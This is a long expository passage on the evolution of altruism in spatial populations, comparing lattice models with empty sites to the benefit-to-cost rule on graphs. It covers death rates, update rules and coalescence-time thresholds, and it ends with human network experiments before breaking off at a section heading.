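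Kuemmerli (2010) describes a related experiment showing how to control competition between such populations. Each population consisted of 18 subpopulations. Six started with only cooperators, six with only cheats and six with an equal mixture. After 24 hours of growth, the researchers spread each subpopulation on an agar plate and selected colonies for the next generation. In the control treatment, with complete dispersal, a colony's chance of selection depended on its plate's productivity relative to the others and on how common its type was on that plate, so more productive subpopulations contributed more colonies. If each plate had contributed equally, a subpopulation's extra growth from cooperation would not have given it more descendants.

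Gardner and West, in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*, explain that dispersal in groups, or budding, can succeed where limited dispersal fails because it relaxes local competition without separating kin. However, the groups may include cheats. *The conditional defector strategies can violate the most crucial supporting mechanisms* simulated populations that began with 90 per cent cooperators and in which dispersal was a heavy burden. Cooperators won nearly all of the 15 runs without group dispersal, but died out in all 48 runs with it, where cheats could share that burden. Budding therefore helps only as long as the groups consist mostly of relatives.

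Other experiments with the same species fit the lattice condition better. One, summarised by the University of Zurich, followed siderophore production for 1,200 generations in nine environments and found particularly strong selection for more cooperation where individuals dispersed less. The Scientist's *Cooperation and Cheating* reports that producers also had higher fitness in a viscous medium, where the iron-loaded siderophores did not travel far. This may explain part of the difference between the experiments, because a viscous medium keeps relatives together and also keeps siderophores near the cells that made them, whereas changing how cells move between subpopulations affects only which cells live and compete together.

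## How death rates change the condition, and why it matters which trait altruism affects

Under pair approximation, the death rate does not affect the threshold for altruists to invade if both types die at the same rate and altruism changes only birth rates. A higher death rate separates neighbouring altruists sooner, but unlike migration, it does not work against altruism in this case. Death rates matter when the cost or benefit of altruism affects survival.

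### Equal death rates

Deaths break up pairs of altruists, but they also open sites where altruists can place offspring, and at the threshold the two effects cancel out. For z = 4, b_0 = 2 and no migration, selfish players occupy about 90 per cent of the sites if d = 0.2, 40 per cent if d = 1 and 9 per cent if d = 1.4, yet the required ratio is 5.33 in all three populations. At d = 1.5 the selfish population dies out.

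The same holds if individuals move, because Lion and Gandon's expression for the assortment does not contain the death rate either.

The death rate can still matter if the established population is already altruistic. Le Galliard and colleagues find that selection generally favours altruism in species with high birth rates and low death rates. In a mobile, altruistic population, a low death rate keeps relatives together by filling the habitat.

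### When altruism shortens the altruist's life

An animal that warns others of a predator may be the first to be caught. To represent such a risk, let help raise the neighbours' birth rates as before, but let the cost C raise the altruist's death rate instead of lowering its birth rate:

b_A = b_0 + Bφ q_{A|A} and d_A = d + C.

Stacey's general criterion allows for different death rates. Without migration it becomes

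b_A/d_A > b_S/d_S.

Each side is the number of times that an individual attempts to reproduce in an average lifetime. At the threshold q_{A|A} is still 1/z, since d_A cancels from the balance of births and deaths just as d did. Inserting the rates gives

B/C > [z²/(z − 1)] × b_0/d.

For z = 4, b_0 = 2, d = 1 and B = 1, the critical cost falls from 0.1875 to 0.094, and the required ratio B/C doubles from 5.33 to 10.67. The altruists in the running example, with C = 0.1, can therefore no longer invade. Selfish players make 2 birth attempts per lifetime. Altruists make 2.09 when the cost lowers their birth rate, but only 2.1875/1.1, or 1.99, when it raises their death rate.

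The reason is that half of all attempts to reproduce fail for lack of space. An altruist that makes 0.1 fewer attempts per unit of time has only 0.05 fewer offspring, whereas raising its death rate by 0.1 adds the full 0.1 deaths per unit of time. The benefit still consists of extra attempts, half of which fail. The mismatch is greater in a fuller habitat. With b_0 = 10, nine in ten attempts fail and the required ratio is 53.

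### When help keeps neighbours alive

Now suppose that help lowers death rates, so that a player surrounded by altruists dies at rate d − B, and that altruism again raises an altruist's own death rate by C. The average altruist then dies at rate d − B q_{A|A} + C, and all birth rates are equal. Inserting this average into the criterion gives an invasion limit that is almost twice as high as it should be, C < B q_{A|A}, or C < 0.25B on a square lattice.

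The criterion assumes that a player's death rate does not depend on who is next to it, but now it does. For z = 4 and q_{A|A} = 1/4, and leaving out the cost, the death rates of different players are these:

| Player | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Altruist next to an altruist | d − 0.4375B |
| Altruist next to a selfish player or an empty site | d − 0.1875B |
| Average altruist | d − 0.25B |
| Selfish player next to an altruist | d − 0.25B |
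| Average selfish player | d |

An altruist known to have an altruistic neighbour receives B/4 from that neighbour and, on average, 0.1875B from the other three. It dies less often than the average altruist. Selfish players next to altruists also live longer than other selfish players. The sites around an altruist therefore stay occupied longer, leaving it less room for offspring.

When the invasion matrix includes the separate death rates, the critical cost under weak selection is about 0.1375B. For B = 0.1 and C = 0.02, altruists have the same birth rate as selfish players and a lower average death rate, 0.995 against 1. But they still decline at a rate of about 0.005, because only 49.5 per cent of the sites around them are empty, compared with 50 per cent around selfish players.

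Le Galliard and colleagues anticipated this difference. In their model, altruism affects births, and they found competition for space negligible. They expected this competition to be stronger if altruism reduced mortality instead, because fewer deaths would open fewer sites. They added that competition need not become stronger if sites open mainly through environmental disturbances, which altruism does not prevent.

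### Four combinations of benefit and cost

Lion and Gandon, in *Life History, Habitat Saturation and the Evolution of Fecundity and Survival Altruism* (2010), compared the four cases in which altruism raises the recipient's birth rate or survival and lowers the altruist's birth rate or survival. Their model has no migration and assumes weak selection.

Let h = d/b_0 again be the empty share of a player's neighbours, and D the assortment. The conditions then contain one further quantity,

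K = (1/z)[D + (1 − h − D)/(1 + h − D)],

which measures how much of the value of keeping neighbours alive is lost to crowding. In the running example h = 1/2 and D = 1/4, so K = 0.1125. Crowding therefore removes 45 per cent of the benefit, which would otherwise be 0.25B.

| Help improves | Altruists pay in | Altruists spread if | Highest C/B | Lowest B/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survival | births | (D − K)B > hC | 0.275 | 3.6 |
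| births | births | φhDB > hC | 0.188 | 5.3 |
| survival | survival | (D − K)B > C | 0.138 | 7.3 |
| births | survival | φhDB > C | 0.094 | 10.7 |

The last two columns apply the conditions to the running example, using the pair-approximation value of D. Altruism is favoured most when the benefit is to survival and the cost is to births, and least in the reverse case. The factor h causes this ranking by reducing any cost or benefit to births, because attempts to reproduce fail without an empty site. Crowding reduces a survival benefit more than a birth benefit, but in this example the survival benefit is still worth more.

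Lion and Gandon tested these predictions on a random regular network of 900 sites, in which every site has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours. In each trial, they introduced a single mutant with a small investment in altruism into a selfish population and recorded whether its descendants took over. They ran a million trials for each combination of cost and habitat saturation, and counted altruism as favoured if it took over significantly more often than a neutral mutant.

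The simulations needed so many runs because takeovers are rare. In the running example, pair approximation predicts about 360 individuals on 900 sites. In a population of that size, a neutral mutant takes over in about 2,800 of every million runs. With a million runs, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 4 per cent in either direction. The simulations confirmed the order of the four cases.

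They also showed that the effect of habitat saturation depends on whether altruism reduces the altruist's birth rate or its survival. If it reduces the birth rate, altruism evolves somewhat more easily in a fuller habitat. When the benefit to neighbors is also an increase in birth rate, pair approximation predicts no effect of saturation, but assortment in simulations rises as the habitat fills. If altruism reduces the altruist's survival, it evolves less easily in a fuller habitat and cannot evolve at complete saturation. When the benefit is also to survival, this is because K equals D at complete saturation, so competition cancels the whole benefit, as in Taylor's model of patches.

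This partly contradicts earlier work by Taylor and Irwin, who found that longer survival favours altruism and that it makes no difference whether altruism reduces the altruist's own births or its survival. Their population always filled its habitat, so longer lives could make neighbours more closely related without making them more crowded. On the lattice, a lower death rate necessarily leaves fewer empty sites. Lion and Gandon stress that their own results also depend on the assumption that crowding limits births but not survival.

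Real altruism may not fit just one of the four cases. In many birds, mammals and insects, some individuals help others to breed instead of breeding themselves. These helpers seem to give up births of their own to increase the breeders' births, but Lion and Gandon cite evidence that they can also prolong the breeders' lives, by reducing the breeders' workload or allowing them to invest less in their eggs. Helping can also raise or lower the helper's own survival.

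Biologists have explained helping both by a shortage of places to breed and by low adult mortality. In the lattice model these explanations are hard to separate, because low mortality causes the shortage. Comparisons between species can mislead for the same reason. Even if helping is more common in longer-lived species, lower mortality within one of them might still work against helping.

### Costs that depend on company

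The conditions so far assume a constitutive cost, which an altruist bears whether or not it has neighbours. If the cost is conditional, meaning proportional to the number of neighbours helped, empty sites favour altruism when the benefit and the cost both affect births. Lion and Gandon found the same for all four combinations of benefit and cost affecting births or deaths.

For z = 4 and d = 1, the equations in their appendix, with the assortment again set to 1/4, give these values for the highest possible C/B:

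| Help improves | Altruists pay in | b_0 = 4 | b_0 = 2 | b_0 = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| survival | births | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| births | births | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| survival | survival | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| births | survival | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The share of a player's neighbouring sites that are empty rises from a quarter in the b_0 = 4 column to two thirds in the b_0 = 1.5 column. The value above 1 arises because C counts attempts to reproduce, a third of which fail, whereas B counts deaths prevented. It does not mean that altruism can spread while destroying more than it creates.

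### Altruism at the edge of extinction

The value in the third row of the table approaches 1 as the selfish population nears extinction. If the benefit and the conditional cost both affect survival, any benefit greater than the cost is then enough for altruists to invade. Klemm and Khalil (2020), in *Altruism in populations at the extinction transition*, reached the same result with a model that does not require weak selection.

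In their model every individual attempts to reproduce at rate 1. A selfish player with n_A altruists among its z neighbours dies at rate d(1 − n_A/z). An altruist with n neighbours of either type dies at rate

d(1 − n_A/z + (C/B) n/z).

If the cost C equals the benefit B, altruists surrounded by altruists gain no net benefit, and a population of altruists dies out at the same baseline death rate as a selfish one. If C is less than B, altruists lower each other's death rate and can survive at baseline death rates that would wipe out a selfish population. For four neighbours, pair approximation predicts that a selfish population persists up to a baseline death rate of d = 0.75. A population of altruists persists up to d = 0.90 if C is a quarter of B, and up to d = 0.76 if C is nine tenths of B.

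As the baseline death rate rises, the population passes through four states:

1. Only selfish players persist.
2. Altruists and selfish players coexist.
3. Only altruists persist.
4. The population dies out.

While altruists and selfish players coexist, the total population grows as the death rate rises, because the number of altruists increases by more than the number of selfish players falls. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, altruists die out at every death rate.

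Klemm and Khalil found the same sequence in simulations on square lattices of 50 by 50 sites, and other lattice sizes gave almost identical results. This matters because pair approximation is least reliable near extinction. It puts the selfish population's limit at 0.75, but the limit on the square lattice is about 0.62. The simulations did not allow the last individual of either type to die, so they show where altruists can persist but not how often a single mutant succeeds.

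In another simulation, the baseline death rate rose from the edges of the lattice towards the middle. Altruists were most common next to the uninhabitable zone. Klemm and Khalil expect a population in a deteriorating environment to pass through the same states over time. As partial support, they cite an experiment in which repeatedly diluted yeast populations were more likely to survive if they had more cooperative cells.

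Other models also predict that harsh conditions make cooperation easier. In *The evolution of cooperation on fragmented landscapes*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2010) used pair approximation to study the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, in a habitat with destroyed sites. Payoffs affected birth rates, and cooperation evolved more easily in harsh environments. This result is compatible with a threshold that does not depend on the death rate, because a player of this game incurs costs only when it meets someone, and such conditional costs make empty sites favourable to cooperation.

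A higher death rate does not always favor cooperation. *Moderate death rates can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (2019) simulated a square lattice of 10,000 sites that began full, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

The share of cooperators was highest at moderate death rates. When deaths were rare, defectors could exploit cooperators in a population without gaps. Frequent deaths eliminated defectors first but also made cooperators scarcer. Because both types were common at the start, these runs do not test whether rare altruists can invade.

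Help must also be able to affect survival. In the one-dimensional lattice model of *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation* (2026), a player's chance of dying depends on both its payoff and the quality of its environment. A neighbour's help hardly affects survival in the worst environments, where death is certain whatever the payoff, or in the best ones, where almost nobody dies.

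### When selection removes the altruism a population needs

Selection may not preserve altruists even where they can survive and selfish players cannot. Le Galliard and colleagues describe populations in which selection reduces altruism until the population dies out.

One of their examples has four neighbours per site, a death rate of 1 and a birth rate of 2 for immobile, selfish individuals. Each unit of mobility lowers the birth rate by 0.1, so at a migration rate of 10 it is only 1. Selfish individuals then cannot persist. Altruists can, if they help each other enough. Suppose that each invests u in altruism, at a cost of 0.2u. If x is the resulting average birth rate, the empty share of an individual's neighbours is 1/x, and pair approximation gives

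x = 1 − 0.2u + 0.75u(1 − 1/x).

For u = 10, the stable solution is x = 5, so four fifths of an individual's neighbouring sites are occupied. For each unit of investment it gives up, a mutant that invests slightly less saves 0.2 and loses at most 0.1875 in help from relatives. Selection therefore lowers u, regardless of the effect on the population.

As u falls, individuals receive less help and fewer sites are occupied. At u = 5.7, about half of the neighbouring sites are still occupied. Below that value, the equation has no solution and the population collapses. In Le Galliard and colleagues' simulations with these parameters, altruism also declined until the population reached the boundary of extinction.

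A population could get into this position if it became highly altruistic while its members moved little, and a change in the environment later made them more mobile. Le Galliard and colleagues suggest that such extinctions may help explain why social species are rare.

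## The rule for graphs with no empty sites: benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of neighbours

In the lattice model, sites can empty and fill, so the population can grow, shrink or die out. Evolutionary graph theory assumes that every site is always occupied, so each newcomer replaces somebody. For such populations, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection can favour altruism if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. This result requires a death to come before each birth, because selection does not favour altruism at any ratio when the birth comes first.

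### The donation game on a graph

A graph consists of sites and the links between them, and in a regular graph every site has the same number of links. In this literature, altruists are called cooperators (C), selfish players are called defectors (D), and k is the number of neighbours.

In the donation game, a cooperator gives each of its k neighbours a benefit b, at a cost c to itself per neighbour. With i cooperating neighbours, a cooperator's payoff is bi − kc and a defector's is bi. The benefit B and cost C of the lattice model correspond to kb and kc, so b/c equals B/C.

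Fitness is again 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, starting at a random site among N − 1 defectors, has a fixation probability above 1/N.

### Four ways of replacing a player

An update rule specifies who replaces whom. Four are common:

- Death–birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the site, each with a probability proportional to its fitness.
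- Birth–death: an individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Imitation: a random individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, each with a probability proportional to the fitness of the player who has it.
- Pairwise comparison: a random individual compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour, and is more likely to copy the neighbour the better the neighbour has done.

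Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the first three are almost equivalent in a mixed population but lead to very different outcomes on graphs.

As an example of death–birth updating, suppose a defector dies when k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.01. Two of its neighbours are cooperators, each with two cooperating neighbours. The other two are defectors, each with one cooperating neighbour. The cooperators each have a payoff of 10 − 4 = 6 and a fitness of 1.05, and the defectors each have a payoff of 5 and a fitness of 1.04. A cooperator's offspring therefore fills the site with probability 2.10/4.18, or 50.2 per cent. If b were 3, the probability would be 49.8 per cent.

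### Deriving the rule

Since there are no empty sites, pair approximation needs only two unknowns, p_C and q_{C|C}. Without selection, p_C does not change on average, so under weak selection it changes at a rate proportional to w. The local density q_{C|C} changes even without selection, because offspring settle next to their parents. It therefore reaches its equilibrium before p_C has changed much.

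That equilibrium follows from counting the links between cooperators:

1. When a cooperator's offspring replaces a dead defector, it gains one link to its parent and, on average, (k − 1)q_{C|D} links to other cooperators.
2. When a defector's offspring replaces a dead cooperator, (k − 1)q_{C|C} links between cooperators disappear. The parent is a defector, so only the other k − 1 neighbours count.
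3. Without selection, the two kinds of replacement are equally frequent, so the gains and losses balance if 1 + (k − 1)q_{C|D} = (k − 1)q_{C|C}.

Rearranging gives

q_{C|C} − q_{C|D} = 1/(k − 1).

This assortment is the same whether cooperators are rare or common. For example, when k = 4 and a tenth of the population cooperates, q_{C|C} is 0.4 and q_{C|D} is 0.067.

Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacated site. The individual that died had helped both of them or neither, so only their other k − 1 neighbours make a difference. Their payoffs, leaving out any help from the dead individual, are

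b(k − 1)q_{C|C} − kc for the cooperator, and

b(k − 1)q_{C|D} for the defector.

Among these k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than the defector has. It therefore gains b and pays kc, and selection favours it if

b/c > k.

With four neighbours the ratio must exceed 4, compared with 5.33 from the lattice threshold z²/(z − 1).

To get from this comparison to a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treat p_C as a quantity that drifts at random with a slight bias. For the donation game in a large population, their formula reduces to

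ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(b − kc)/2,

where ρ_C is the fixation probability of a single cooperator. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated invasions for each setting, on graphs of 100 and 500 individuals with an average of 2 to 10 neighbours. The graphs included cycles, lattices, random regular graphs and scale-free networks, in which a few individuals have very many neighbours. The rule was a good approximation on all of them, but the ratio needed was always somewhat higher than k, especially in the smaller populations and on irregular graphs with many links.

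### Why the other update rules are less favourable

Under birth–death updating, the number of cooperators changes only when a player replaces a neighbour of the other type, so the competition is between a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help on average. Only the cooperator bears the cost c of helping each of its k neighbours, so its average payoff is lower by kc, however large b is.

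Pairwise comparison fails for the same reason: the two players compared are always neighbours. In *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026), the general condition for this rule contains only payoff differences between linked players. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also state in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* that cooperation cannot evolve on regular graphs under either rule unless the game changes over time.

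Imitation mixes the two kinds of competition. A neighbour whose strategy might be copied competes with the other neighbours, as in death–birth updating, and also with the individual who is choosing. In the first kind of contest, a cooperator's payoff exceeds a defector's by b − kc on average, and in the second it falls short by kc. Under pair approximation, the two kinds of contest between unlike players have weights in the ratio k to 2, so selection favours cooperation if

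k(b − kc) − 2kc > 0, or b/c > k + 2.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also obtain this result by adding a loop to every site, which makes each individual its own neighbour. A loop has two ends, so it adds two to the number of connections.

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, explain the effect of the update rule in terms of kinship. When an altruist helps a neighbour have more offspring under birth–death updating, the extra offspring displace that neighbour's neighbours. These include the altruist itself, so on average they are more closely related to the altruist than the helped neighbour is. Under death–birth updating, the extra offspring reduce the number of offspring left by individuals two steps from the helped neighbour, and these individuals are no more closely related to the altruist than that neighbour is.

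For birth–death updating on symmetric graphs, Taylor and colleagues find that the total effect of an altruistic act, weighted by relatedness, is −b − c(N − 1), where b is the altruist's total benefit to others and c is the total cost. This is negative for any positive b and c. The condition of Nowak and colleagues for a mixed population contains the same expression with the opposite sign, so living on a graph makes no difference to altruists under this update rule.

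### The exact threshold in a finite population

Pair approximation is exact on an infinite tree, where no path leads back to its starting point without retracing its steps. Real populations are finite, and lattices contain many loops. Taylor and colleagues avoided both problems by calculating relatedness directly. Their result applies to graphs so symmetric that any two individuals could trade places without changing the pattern of links. For death–birth updating, cooperation then requires

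b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 individuals and four neighbours each, the threshold is 98/(25 − 2), or 4.26. The table gives further values.

| Individuals, N | Two neighbours | Four neighbours | Ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 | 6.00 | no ratio is enough |
| 100 | 2.04 | 4.26 | 12.25 |
| 500 | 2.01 | 4.05 | 10.38 |

The threshold approaches k as the population grows, and cooperation becomes impossible once k reaches half of N. Population size therefore explains at least part of the gap between the simple rule and the simulations of Ohtsuki and colleagues. That gap was smaller for 500 individuals than for 100.

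Taylor and colleagues tested the formula on graphs of 6 to 20 individuals with three neighbours each, running 10,000 simulations for each combination of population size and benefit. The cost was a tenth of an individual's baseline number of offspring, which is hardly weak selection, but the formula still predicted the outcomes accurately.

### The exact threshold on any graph

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) extended the exact result to every connected graph, including graphs whose links differ in strength. Its method traces ancestry backwards in time.

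Under weak selection, the mixture of types around each site is almost the same as without selection. Without selection, death–birth updating fills a vacated site with the offspring of a random neighbour. The occupant's parent therefore lived at a random neighbouring site, its grandparent at a random neighbour of that site, and so on. Traced back in time, each line of descent is a random walk on the graph, and the walks from two occupants first meet at their most recent common ancestor.

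The calculation takes three steps:

1. For every pair of sites i and j, find the coalescence time τ_ij, the expected number of steps before walks from i and j meet. It is zero if i = j. Otherwise one of the two walkers, chosen at random, takes a step, so τ_ij is 1 plus the average coalescence time from the positions that can result. This gives one linear equation for each pair of sites.
2. Average these times over pairs of sites that are the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Call the averages t_1, t_2 and t_3 for walks of one, two and three steps.
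3. Calculate the threshold, t_2/(t_3 − t_1).

The formula in step 3 again compares a cooperator with a rival for a vacated site, who is two steps away. Let T be the expected time until one type has taken over. On average, the two ends of an n-step walk have the same type for a time T − t_n. While the cooperator's line lasts, it pays c for the entire time T and receives b for a time T − t_1, when its neighbour also cooperates. The rival pays c for a time T − t_2. It receives b for a time T − t_3, because the rival's neighbours are three steps from the first cooperator. Selection favours cooperation if

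−cT + b(T − t_1) > −c(T − t_2) + b(T − t_3).

T cancels, which leaves b(t_3 − t_1) > ct_2.

For a regular graph, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the averages as t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3. With N = 100 and k = 4 they are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is 98/(122 − 99), again 4.26.

These averages also show why pair approximation works so well here, even on lattices full of loops. On a regular graph, Allen and colleagues find that lengthening a walk from n to n + 1 steps changes the average coalescence time by N × r_n − 1, where r_n is the chance that an n-step walk ends where it began. The threshold involves walks of at most three steps, so the only return probabilities it requires are r_0, r_1 and r_2. These equal 1, 0 and 1/k, whether or not the graph has loops. A square lattice and a random regular graph of the same size,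 both with four neighbours per site, therefore have exactly the same threshold.

On irregular graphs, the number of neighbours can be a poor guide to the threshold. A star, in which one central individual is linked to all the others, has an infinite threshold, because a walk of either one or three steps always has the centre at one end and an outer individual at the other, so t_1 and t_3 are equal. Joining the centres of two large stars lowers the threshold to 2.5. If the centres of many such stars are all linked, the threshold approaches 1.5, which is below the average number of neighbours, 2.

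Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio for 1.3 million random graphs of 100 to 150 individuals. Cooperation was possible on 71 per cent of them, but always required a ratio above the average number of neighbours. Most of the others had negative thresholds, so selection can favour spite, which is paying a cost to harm others. Meeting the simple rule is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for cooperation on typical networks, and the linked stars are an exception.

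Strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. If each individual has three links of strength 1 and one of strength s, a larger s makes the two partners on that link interact and replace each other more often. In a large population, the benefit-to-cost ratio must then exceed (s + 3)²/(s² + 3) for cooperation to be favoured. This threshold is 4 when all links are equally strong, but only 1.64 when s is 10. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) use an effective number of neighbours to describe such effects on graphs where every individual's links have the same total strength.

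### What the exact method cannot yet do

Wang and colleagues' review describes pair approximation and coalescence times as complementary to simulation. Pair approximation gives simple formulas, including for games with many players and strategies, but it assumes an infinite population and a regular graph with no triangles of mutual neighbours. Triangles don't affect the donation game's threshold under death–birth updating. But in the public goods game, where each player's contribution benefits a whole group, the exact threshold depends on the number of triangles in the graph, which pair approximation leaves out.

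The exact method works on any graph, but it needs a lot of memory. A population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of different sites, each with its own equation. According to Wang and colleagues, a personal laptop runs out of memory at about this size, and the largest reported solution is for about 5,000 individuals. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 sites. The memory limit matters mainly for irregular graphs, because regular graphs have a formula.

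Both methods also rely on weak selection. In Allen and colleagues' simulations on four kinds of irregular graph, the exact thresholds remained accurate when cooperation lowered fitness by 2.5 per cent, as other researchers have measured in yeast. With stronger selection, fixation can stop being a useful criterion. Wang and colleagues simulated death–birth updating on a lattice of 100 by 100 sites, where the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 1.7 times that for mutual cooperation. One type soon took over at a selection strength of 0.01, but at 0.1 cooperators and defectors persisted together in shifting clusters.

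### Tests with people

The rule can also apply to learning, if people copy neighbours who do well. Two large experiments with people on fixed networks reached opposite conclusions.

In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 of them on a 25-by-25 lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an irregular network, where each had between 2 and 16. In every round, each student chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

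These payoffs do not separate into a benefit and a cost, but they have an equivalent ratio. A partner's cooperation raises a cooperator's payoff by 7 and a defector's by 10, for a total of 17. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 against a cooperator and by nothing against a defector, for a total of 3. The ratio is 17/3, or 5.67, which exceeds both the lattice's four neighbours and the irregular network's average of 3.13. The experiment therefore met the rule for death–birth updating, although on the lattice the ratio fell just short of the 6 required for imitation.

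Cooperation nevertheless fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over 51 rounds, almost identically on both networks. The same students then played 59 more rounds in which the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every time. Cooperation began these rounds at this low level, and the students' earlier experience may have contributed to that.

The students' choices suggest why the network had no effect. Students could see their neighbours' payoffs, but these did not predict what they did next. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated, while those who had just defected showed no such tendency. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that people responded to their neighbours' actions rather than their payoffs. If so, the derivation of the rule does not apply to them, because every update rule in it depends on payoffs.

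Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule directly by varying the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours. (This Rand is a psychologist, not the Rand of the master equation.) Players sat on a virtual ring, linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points.

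In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when the researchers reshuffled them. The difference in the second half of the game was statistically significant, but not by much (P = 0.039).

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online for 15 rounds and combined ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours. In the three of the nine combinations that met the rule, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game, while in the other six it kept falling. Final cooperation was no higher when the ratio equalled the number of neighbours than when it was lower. Cooperators clustered only where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Reshuffling the neighbours removed these clusters, and cooperation then declined even though the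 ratio still met the rule.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio above number of neighbours? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | yes | fell to about 30 per cent |
| Gracia-Lázaro, irregular network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | yes | fell to about 30 per cent |
| Rand, laboratory | 2 | 6 | yes | stayed high |
| Rand, online, three combinations | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | yes | levelled off |
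| Rand, online, six combinations | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | no | kept falling |

The online groups had 24 players on average, and in groups that small the exact threshold is noticeably higher than k. With four neighbours, it is 5.5 for 24 players and 6 for 20. A ratio of 6 with four neighbours therefore met the exact condition in a group of average size, but not in groups of 20 or fewer. The combinations with two neighbours met it easily.

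Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments that found no network effect had used ratios below the number of neighbours. This does not explain the Spanish result, but they note that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, which gives two independent observations despite the number of students, and that high-school students may have experimented more. Frequent experimenting breaks up clusters, which raises the required ratio. In the online games that met the rule, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection only 5.1 per cent of the time. At that rate, the theory requires a ratio of 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four.

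Even where the rule predicted the outcome, people may not have been copying successful neighbours. If b exceeds kc, the help from a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. Rand and colleagues suggest that some people may keep cooperating as long as they do not lose by it. This would produce the same threshold without anyone comparing payoffs with their neighbours.

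## Why the lattice condition and the graph rule differ

With four neighbours per site, altruists need a benefit-to-cost ratio above 5.33 on the lattice, but only above 4 on a graph with death–birth updating. Ohtsuki and colleagues attributed this gap to different definitions of success. Lion and Gandon later attributed it to differences in what offspring compete for. Part of the gap also comes from pair approximation.

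### The same units

In the donation game, B = zb and C = zc, so B/C equals b/c. For example, with four neighbours (z = 4), b = 5 and c = 1 correspond to B = 20 and C = 4, and both ratios are 5. The conversion works because an altruist on the lattice incurs the full C even if some neighbouring sites are empty.

| Neighbours, z | Death–birth, z | Lattice with empty sites, z²/(z − 1) | Imitation, z + 2 |
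|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.14 | 10 |

The lattice threshold is the death–birth threshold divided by φ, which makes it 50 per cent higher with three neighbours and 14 per cent higher with eight.

### Invasion or fixation

Ohtsuki and colleagues noticed this difference and did not find it surprising. The lattice condition tests whether a few altruists increase in number, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole process until the last selfish player dies.

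These two tests can disagree if a type's advantage changes sign as it becomes common, as happens with tit-for-tat. In the donation game the sign stays the same. For this game, the general formula in the supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues makes the expected change in p proportional to

w p(1 − p)(b − zc).

Rare altruists therefore increase on average if b/c > z, so testing for invasion gives the same rule as testing for a fixation probability above 1/N in a large population. When Lion and Gandon measured fixation probabilities in the model with empty sites, the outcome still depended on whether Bφ times the assortment exceeded C.

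### One condition, two values of assortment

Let D again be the assortment. Lion and Gandon show that both thresholds are cases of

BφD > C.

If offspring need an empty site, pair approximation gives D = 1/z, and the condition is B/C > z²/(z − 1). If every site is full and a death precedes each birth, D = 1/(z − 1), and the condition is B/C > z because φ/(z − 1) = 1/z.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared their rule to Hamilton's, with 1/z in place of relatedness. Lion and Gandon reply that the assortment in Ohtsuki and colleagues' supplement is 1/(z − 1). Multiplying this by φ, the share of neighbours that can help a parent competing for a site, gives 1/z.

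When an altruist and a selfish individual compete for a site, each has z − 1 other neighbours, and the altruist has on average (z − 1)D more altruists among them. This excess is (z − 1)/z on the lattice and exactly 1 on the full graph. With four neighbours, the excess on the lattice is 0.75, so the extra help is worth 0.75b. This must exceed the cost of 4c, which requires b/c > 5.33. On the full graph, the extra help is worth b and the cost is the same, so a ratio above 4 is enough.

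### How much of the gap comes from the closure

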